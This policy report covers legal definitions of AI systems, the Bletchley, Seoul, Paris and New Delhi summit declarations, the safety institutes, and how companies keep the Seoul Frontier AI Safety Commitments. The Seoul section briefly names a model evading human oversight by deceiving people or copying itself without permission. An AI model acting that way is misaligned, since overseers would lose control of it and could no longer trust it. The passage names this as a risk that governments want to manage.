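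It is uncertain whether the EU definition covers the regression models that lenders use. The Commission mentions linear and logistic regression among established methods that can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and suggests that many years of use can indicate that a system belongs in this group. A bank could rely on that passage, since lenders have used regression for decades. However, the passage appears under a heading on mathematical optimisation, and its examples concern computing performance and do not mention decisions about people.

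The arguments for including the credit model are stronger. Under Recital 12, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", so it is hard to see how a model could infer and still count as basic data processing. The Commission also recognises supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, as an AI technique. A regression trained on loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted" fits that description. Since the AI Act generally treats the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, a bank that dropped its regression from its list of AI systems would take a considerable legal risk.

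A chatbot whose language model stays fixed between versions still counts as an AI system in the EU, where adaptiveness is optional. The OECD's note refers only to "some" systems that continue to evolve, and the Texas definition doesn't mention adaptiveness. Korea's definition refers to "various levels" of adaptability. In theory, this could mean that every system needs at least a little, but the phrase more naturally describes a range that includes systems with none.

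Colorado's law again differs. It does not cover a chatbot that gives consumers information or recommendations if nobody intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit using it for them. The same chatbot would be covered if a landlord used it to score prospective tenants and those scores affected who got a home.

### One inventory, different duties

A shared definition mainly benefits a firm by letting it keep one inventory of its AI systems for several countries. Staff can ask the same questions about each product: what it is for, what input it receives, how it produces an output and what that output affects. The answers help the firm decide whether a law covers the product, and they can also help it respond to regulators. The Texas attorney general, for example, can request a description of a system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, known limitations and monitoring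 when investigating a complaint.

An inventory built strictly on the OECD definition would miss some regulated software, though, such as the hand-written credit rule that Colorado covers. California also has a separate category of "automated decision systems", which the California Senate Judiciary Committee says includes tools derived from statistical modelling and data analytics. The state's technology department must inventory the high-risk systems that state agencies use, so a supplier to those agencies may need to identify them. A firm would be safer listing all software that helps make decisions about people, then recording which legal definitions each item meets.

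Jurisdictions that define an AI system the same way still impose different duties. Suppose a multinational uses machine learning to rank job applicants. In the EU, the tool will usually be a high-risk AI system, subject to requirements such as documentation and human oversight. Korea's Act includes employment assessments among the uses that can make a system "high-impact". In Texas, the firm must not develop or use the tool with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but a disparate effect on a protected group does not by itself prove that intent. Colorado requires notices and an opportunity for human review where commercially reasonable.

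The Commission uses a spam filter trained on labelled emails as a standard example of an AI system, but also states that the "vast majority" of AI systems will have no regulatory requirements under the Act. Colorado's legislators excluded spam filters by name.

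## Summit declarations: what governments have promised each other

Governments issued five main declarations at the first four AI summits, including two in Seoul, where leaders and ministers endorsed separate ones. All five are non-binding, and none includes a reporting requirement or a procedure for withdrawing.

The EU treated the Paris statement as a minor item. On 4 February 2025, six days before the summit opened, officials asked member states' ambassadors to approve it in writing as a non-binding instrument (*Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, Council of the European Union, 2025). This timing suggests that diplomats had probably settled most of the wording before the leaders arrived.

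Some promises in these texts are easier to check than others. Sometimes governments only state a shared concern, so there is little they could later fail to do. Sometimes they promise to co-operate, for example by sharing research "as appropriate", which they can do with very little effort. In a few cases they promise to produce something specific, such as a report, an institution or a set of proposals, and outsiders can later check whether it exists.

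| Text | Endorsed by | Shared concern | Promise to co-operate | Checkable product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, then New Zealand | Catastrophic harm from frontier AI | Support joint research on safety | Another summit in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Rapid advances in AI | Share research and information about models | A network of safety institutes |
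| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Weapons and loss of human oversight | Work on guidelines for safety testing | Proposals on risk thresholds before Paris |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Digital divides, energy use, jobs | Support a dialogue at the United Nations | A public-interest AI platform and observatories |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Unequal access to AI | Voluntary sharing of tools and knowledge | None, though it lists voluntary platforms |

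### Bletchley Park: agreement on severe risks

The United States and China were among the countries that endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The governments agreed that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at the time, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or by no longer following human intentions. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

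The signatories planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop their own risk-based policies, recognising that countries' approaches might differ. A government could therefore license frontier models, rely on existing law or wait for more evidence without contradicting the declaration. The signatories also attributed "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety to frontier developers and encouraged them to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities, but this was advice, since no company signed the declaration.

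The summit's most durable results came from outside the declaration. The British government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test advanced models and research their safety. It also announced a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists its members as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China had endorsed the declaration but was not in this group. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

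### Seoul: a small group and a larger one

In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), the leaders named safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. They supported one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, recognised the importance of interoperability between countries' rules, and noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made by companies.

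The annex contains the more practical promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that the governments had agreed to launch a network of safety institutes. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) is worded more cautiously. In it, the governments expressed a "shared ambition" to develop such a network and listed steps they "may" take, including monitoring safety incidents, creating evaluations together and sharing information about models' capabilities and risks.

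The next day, ministers from a larger group of governments issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not endorse this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand did. Of the five declarations, it is the most specific about severe risks. The ministers named two: a model might give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

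The ministers also recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models available in their countries. This is the closest any of these texts comes to a promise to regulate, but a framework can be voluntary, and the ministers set no date for establishing one. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

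### Paris: the American and British refusals

Participants from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit. Press reports differ slightly on how many signed its statement, but the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 signatories: 58 countries, including China, India and France, plus the EU and the African Union Commission.

The signatories' priorities included wider access to AI, competitive markets, good jobs and environmental sustainability. They praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing co-operation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised only to "keep addressing" AI's risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. They did not mention weapons, loss of human control or risk thresholds.

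Several of the projects they announced are easy to check. The founding members of a public-interest AI platform announced its launch, and France announced a $400 million endowment for Current AI, a foundation that supports open datasets and tools. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, which the International Energy Agency opened in April 2025.

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris summit declaration. A British spokesperson told the BBC, in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that the government agreed with much of the text but wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and a fuller treatment of national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied following Washington, but the University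 of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* attributed Britain's refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States.

The American government gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette. *France's AI Action Summit*, from CSIS, reports that the government disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity and diversity. In a speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off".

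Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the Paris list. Their absence drew far less attention, and it does not necessarily mean they objected, because a government may not have finished its internal approvals.

### New Delhi: 92 endorsements

Published counts of the countries and organisations that joined the New Delhi Declaration range from 86 to 92, mainly because governments kept joining after the summit and some reports counted only countries. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations when the Indian government announced the text on 21 February 2026. By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

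Indian official websites also carry different lists. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names. The fullest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, for a total of 92. It includes 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Among the countries are the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Russia. Of the 28 original Bletchley countries, only Nigeria and Türkiye are absent.

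The governments organised the declaration around seven themes, including access to AI resources, science, skills and energy efficiency. Under most of them, they "take note of" a voluntary initiative. Under "Secure and Trusted AI", they recognise the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. These phrases only acknowledge that a project exists, so a government could choose not to contribute to the Commons without breaking any commitment it made in New Delhi.

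In the declaration, the governments wrote about security, trustworthiness and robustness without using the words "risk" or "safety". They endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures", and some companies made separate commitments at the summit.

### The safety institutes and their network

The promise to build safety institutes has had the most lasting results, although governments have since changed what some of the institutes are for.

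The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The institute now concentrates on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the institute to publish a letter on the growing risks from AI and offered its expertise to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

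In the United States, the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The centre still arranges voluntary tests of companies' models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Commerce Department also told it to assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, a task at odds with the co-operative purpose leaders had described in Seoul.

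Neither change broke a promise, because the Seoul leaders supported "AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions", which allows for a body with a different name and purpose. Even a country that closed its institute could argue that it had only promised to support existing efforts, though few observers would consider that within the spirit of the declaration.

The international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined although it had not signed the leaders' declaration, and Germany and Italy, which had signed it, took part only through the EU. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its title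 as well.

The network's new name describes its work quite well. It can help governments agree on how to measure what a model can do, but each government decides what to do about the result, and the network has no authority to make one country accept another's test. Shared methods could still help developers, because institutes that test in similar ways may ask for similar access and evidence.

### The International AI Safety Report

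The report that the British government announced at Bletchley Park became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs a large group of independent experts who assess the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to reduce those risks. They do not recommend particular policies.

An interim edition came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, where the ministers noted it and said they looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025. The experts published two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with the technology. They published a second full edition in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

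Governments have kept the promise to produce a report. In the Seoul annex, the leaders also said they intended to use such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". It is much harder to establish whether they have done so. The signatories in Paris and New Delhi did not mention the report in their declarations, although each summit took place within a few weeks of a new edition. Officials may still have read it, but they made no public commitment to act on its findings.

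The Paris statement does not take up the ministers' plan for proposals on risk thresholds, even though they had chosen that summit as their deadline. Companies had promised in Seoul to set their own thresholds, so each developer defines for itself which risks are intolerable. Common thresholds from governments would have given firms in different countries the same reference point and made it harder for a developer to choose a convenient threshold.

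### From severe risks to access and investment

The summit agenda shifted gradually from frontier AI towards investment. The Bletchley governments wrote mainly about frontier AI, but they also mentioned the digital divide and development. In Seoul, ministers covered safety, innovation and inclusivity in separate parts of one statement. By the Paris summit, the host and many guests were more interested in economic opportunity, and the French government announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion there. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged that the New Delhi summit was also strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments.

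Changes of government and of host both contributed to this. Britain and the United States had led the early work on safety, and by early 2025 both had new governments. India, the first host from the Global South, wanted AI's benefits to reach more of the world.

Supporters of the shift can point to growing African participation. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, seven signed in Paris and twelve endorsed the New Delhi text. A summit about frontier models can seem remote to a country with unreliable electricity and few computers, where the cost of computing power and the shortage of skilled staff are immediate problems. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News, in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, that the world would benefit if people stopped seeing AI only as a race between the United States and China.

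Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology director, told delegates in New Delhi that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and isolates developing countries. This is plausible if safety rules are expensive to follow, since large developers can afford them more easily. But it is a weak objection to the agreements governments made at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, which imposed no rules on anyone.

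Critics object that governments moved on before finishing what they had started, and the missing thresholds are the clearest example. The risks ministers described in 2024 remained in 2026, when Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Countries with no frontier developers would also suffer from a biological attack or a loss of control over AI, and they have fewer ways to protect themselves.

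Governments could widen participation without dropping safety, as the Seoul ministers had shown by covering both subjects. The change of subject did not produce firmer promises either. In the New Delhi Declaration, no government promised a stated amount of computing power, money or training by any date. Developing countries gained a larger role in the discussion and a list of voluntary platforms, but the declaration contains few commitments to which they can hold richer countries.

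### What an American signature is worth

The United States refused to endorse a non-binding declaration in Paris but endorsed another in New Delhi a year later, though its position on international rules had not changed. On 20 February 2026, the day before India announced the declaration, Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance "must be local" and criticised international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or sacrificed national self-determination.

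Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the American endorsement of the New Delhi declaration noteworthy, given the earlier refusal to sign the Paris one. The wording of the two texts largely explains the change. In Paris, the signatories called for a "global reflection" on issues including gender equality and linguistic diversity, and they reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance. The New Delhi text contains none of this. Its signatories agreed to work together "while respecting national sovereignty" and repeatedly described initiatives as voluntary.

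The Trump administration could therefore endorse the New Delhi Declaration and reject global governance without contradicting itself. Its signature shows that it found nothing unacceptable in the text, but is very little indication of what the United States will do. Kratsios did, however, tell delegates that some policy frameworks were necessary to earn public trust, and that the administration wanted to help legislators write a national one. A company trying to predict American rules would learn more from that legislative process than from the list of signatories.

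In 2025, the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris text, saying it was too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. Yet it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which is vaguer on global governance and has only a general paragraph on the security of AI systems. The government may have had other objections in Paris, or it may have decided that a second refusal would do more harm than signing.

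A country also stays on a declaration's list of signatories after its government changes. The United States remains on the Bletchley and Seoul lists because the Biden administration endorsed them, even though the next administration holds very different views. A firm that cites an American endorsement as evidence of current policy should check which administration gave it.

### Plans for 2027

In August 2026, the Swiss government set out its broad plans for the June 2027 summit in Geneva (Swissinfo, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, 2026). The summit's theme of innovation and trust could cover both the severe risks discussed at Bletchley Park and the concern about access raised in New Delhi.

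The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their support for both, but governments had already committed to them in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, so the summit deserves only a little of the credit. At the Dialogue's first session, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for AI governance that puts people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). In New Delhi, Kratsios had already criticised the Dialogue for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear".

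The British government has chosen a different forum for its own proposal. The United Kingdom will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham announced four aims, which he called guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
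- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Incident reporting and independent checks could become promises with verifiable results if the G20 agrees on who must report, to whom and how soon. The aim of public confidence is closer to a statement of shared concern. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which should show how specific the British government intends to be.

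Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs both the United States and China on board. The G20 has an advantage over the smaller Seoul group because both countries are members, but it works by consensus, so either could block the text. The American position on global governance makes a new international inspectorate very unlikely. An agreement for each country to arrange its own independent checks would be easier to reconcile with Kratsios's view that governance must be local.

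The outcome also affects British law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government intends to seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. If the G20 negotiations are slow, companies in Britain could wait well beyond 2027 to learn what the law will require of them.

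## Company pledges made at the summits

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a developer assesses severe risks from its frontier models and what it will do about them. They also promised to hold back any model they could not make safe enough. Governments planned in Seoul to agree on common risk thresholds but did not, so frontier developers set their own. In New Delhi in February 2026, companies made two narrower pledges, about usage data and testing in more languages.

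### The signatories and the deadline

The British and Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Nine of the original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China.

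Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20. MLex (2025) named them as the American firms Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI.

The companies had to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The original signatories had almost nine months, and those that joined late had three days.

Two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not sign the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, however, DeepSeek joined 16 other Chinese companies in making domestic safety commitments. They promised to test for severe threats, be open about their models' capabilities and limitations, and set up internal structures for safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found these commitments strikingly similar to the Seoul text.

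### The eight clauses

The commitments apply only to frontier AI. To count as frontier AI, a model or system must "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The main promises are in eight numbered clauses.

| Clause | What companies promised | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Whether the company publishes its assessments |
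| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close models come to them | Whether the framework contains thresholds, reasons and examples |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds | Whether the framework describes specific safeguards |
| IV | Set out what happens at a threshold and, in the extreme, do not develop or deploy | Whether the framework contains the promise, but rarely whether the company keeps it |
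| V | Keep investing in ways to assess and reduce risk | Very little |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Named roles, but not resources |
| VII | Publish how the company carries out clauses I to VI, with exceptions | What the company published, but not what it withheld |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part, if at all | Whether the company has given an explanation |

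Under clause I, companies should assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider outside evaluations where appropriate, such as tests by independent experts or by their home government, meaning the government of the country where they are headquartered.

Under Clauses II to IV, a company decides what level of risk would be intolerable, explains which safeguards will keep its models below that level, and says what it will do if a model reaches it. OpenAI's framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), applies these steps to biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI will not release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches the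 "Critical" threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

Companies can base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to tell when a model has crossed one. They should also explain how they chose the thresholds and align them with international agreements their home governments have joined.

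Clause IV contains the strongest promise. If a company cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The clause has no exception for cases where a competitor goes ahead. However, the company itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The transparency clauses have wider exceptions. Under clause VII, a company can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but it should share more with trusted bodies such as its home government. Under clause VIII, a company could comply by stating that no outsiders are involved in its risk assessments.

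The signatories also affirmed eight "current best practices", including testing by internal and external teams, protecting unreleased models from theft, and publicly reporting what models can and cannot do. They gave no dates or details for these.

### Who has published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps an index of published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, the index listed twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two are harder to classify. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had not set out a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework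 for AI that runs on devices.

An earlier version of METR's list shows the same six companies without a framework, and xAI's framework was still a draft at that time. xAI published the final version in August 2025, six months after the deadline.

More recent evidence shows little change. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework almost 16 months after the deadline. The index does not cover the other four companies, so METR's December list remains the best guide to them.

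Eight of the 20 signatories therefore did not keep the clearest promise in the text, or six if what IBM and Samsung published counts. A company that no longer builds frontier models could answer that it has nothing to report. Mistral and Z.ai could say that their models trail the best American ones, but they chose to sign a pledge about frontier AI, and the British government's list of signatories records no such reservation from either company.

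The Future of Life Institute has rated how far companies have put their published frameworks into practice. It lists those of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. The rating for Anthropic relies on the company's own answer to a survey.

### What the frameworks contain

METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks can be used to check clauses II and IV because it records whether each framework has capability thresholds and conditions for halting work. Nine have capability thresholds. Clause IV covers halting both deployment and development, but only six frameworks have conditions for both. Nine have conditions for halting deployment, eight have conditions for halting development, and Cohere's has neither.

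Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) set a much higher standard in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They compared the same twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process.

One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it treated in an exemplary way, with five possible scores in between. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

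| Company | SaferAI score | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
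| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

The median score was 18%. A hypothetical company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, using only provisions that companies had already adopted. However, competition might discourage a real company from accepting every constraint at once.

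The frameworks were weakest on plans to discover new kinds of risk, for which almost every company scored zero. All the companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive risk officer. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may work better for companies' own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

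A score of 18% shows how far a company met the researchers' aspirational benchmark, not how many of its Seoul promises it kept. The signatories never promised to appoint an executive risk officer or to have an internal audit, so a company could lose marks on both and still comply with clause VI. The researchers acknowledged that AI risk management is much younger than the equivalent in aviation.

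The scores also rate companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short framework may score too low, and one that ignores its detailed promises may score too high. A company could also earn marks for setting a threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a slightly better grade. The researchers also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which finished third. The six frameworks in which METR found thresholds and both halting conditions are also the top six in SaferAI's ranking. This overlap is more informative than the small differences in score, because METR only recorded what was present.

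### The promise to stop

Some of these frameworks have since changed. SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, but METR lists five newer versions, starting with a major revision in February 2026.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic moved from committing to pause towards considering it, depending on what competitors were doing. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer behaves differently. In 2026, both companies endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped together under terms everyone could verify.

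This condition is defensible because if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take its customers and build the same model with fewer safeguards. But if every company waits for the others, none will stop. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

It is less clear whether a conditional pause breaks the Seoul commitments. Clause IV has no condition about competitors, so the natural reading is that each company promised to stop regardless of what the others do. But the signatories also wrote that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", might evolve, and that they would publish their reasons for any change. A company could argue that this lets it revise even the promise to stop. That reading would make clause IV almost worthless, since a company could withdraw the promise just when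 keeping it became expensive.

Even on the generous reading, a company has to explain changes to its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened theirs without clear justification. Outsiders can check this by comparing versions, but it is much harder for them to check whether a company would really stop, because they do not see most of the models it develops or the tests it runs on them.

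### Evidence from the White House commitments

The year before the Seoul summit, the Biden administration began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the companies kept these commitments.

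The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations or has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the full team settled the rest. A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators it met.

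The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. The forum's members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Membership may have helped, because the forum publishes guidance on carrying out voluntary commitments and gives members a way to share information about risks. But its members are also among the largest AI developers, with more staff to write safety documents and more public attention on what they write. All six were in the first group to sign, so they also had slightly more time. The study cannot separate these explanations.

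The scoring also gave companies no credit for work they had not disclosed, although they had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe. However, companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images.

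These results are only partly relevant to Seoul. The eight White House commitments correspond closely to the eight "best practices" that the Seoul signatories affirmed, but they have no equivalent of the thresholds and the promise to stop in clauses II to IV. Only ten of the 20 Seoul signatories were in the White House group, and none of those ten is Chinese, Korean or Emirati. The researchers also stopped collecting evidence before the Seoul deadline.

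The Seoul figures nevertheless show a similar gap between Frontier Model Forum members and other signatories. All six forum members in the study have published a safety framework, compared with six of the other 14 signatories. Among companies that published one, forum members averaged 24% in SaferAI's evaluation and the others averaged 14%. A buyer or regulator who judges the Seoul commitments by the best-known American developers may therefore overestimate how well other signatories are keeping them.

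### A hard case: Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025, saying that it beat rivals on industry tests by "meaningful margins". Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that the release lacked a model card, which describes a model's capabilities, limitations and test results. According to TIME, Google did not publish detailed information about safety tests for more than a month after the release. Google also did not answer questions about whether the British or American safety institute had tested the model, although it had given the British institute access to earlier versions of Gemini.

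That August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google DeepMind told TIME, "We’re fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments."

The pledge's wording gives Google a defence on the timing of its report. The signatories promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly, but not by the day of release, and Clause VII sets no deadline either. Clause I does require a company to assess risks before deployment, but a late report does not prove that the tests were late.

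The delay still matters because a report published at release is often the only sign outsiders have that a company tested its model before releasing it. Customers had also been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for a month before they could read about its risks. If a company can publish a report whenever it likes, it could wait until a newer model has replaced the one described and still claim to have kept its promise.

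The complaint about outside testing is stronger. In its eventual documentation, Google mentioned external testers but did not name them or say whether the British institute was among them. Under clause VIII, a company should explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models' risks, and Google explained very little by mentioning unnamed testers. But it had not specifically promised to give the British institute access. The signatory is Google, which is based in California, so its home government under the commitments is the US government.

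Focusing on release may also be a mistake, because a company's employees can use a powerful model for weeks before the public sees it. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI completed external testing of one model only after a period of broad internal use. Clause I covers a model's whole life, but the signatories did not specifically mention internal use.

xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 is a clearer failure. The company had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released the model without a model card, according to Stelling and colleagues. Its draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cyber tests. The final framework, published a month after the release, no longer contained those thresholds.

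METR still counts xAI's final framework among those with thresholds. However, the passage it quotes refers to thresholds that xAI "may utilize", so an outsider can hardly tell when the company would act. If a developer can remove a threshold after a model has passed it, the threshold does not limit the developer's conduct, even if each version of the framework looks adequate by itself.

### The New Delhi commitments

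India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. They cover AI's effects on work and its performance across languages, and do not change the Seoul promises on severe risks.

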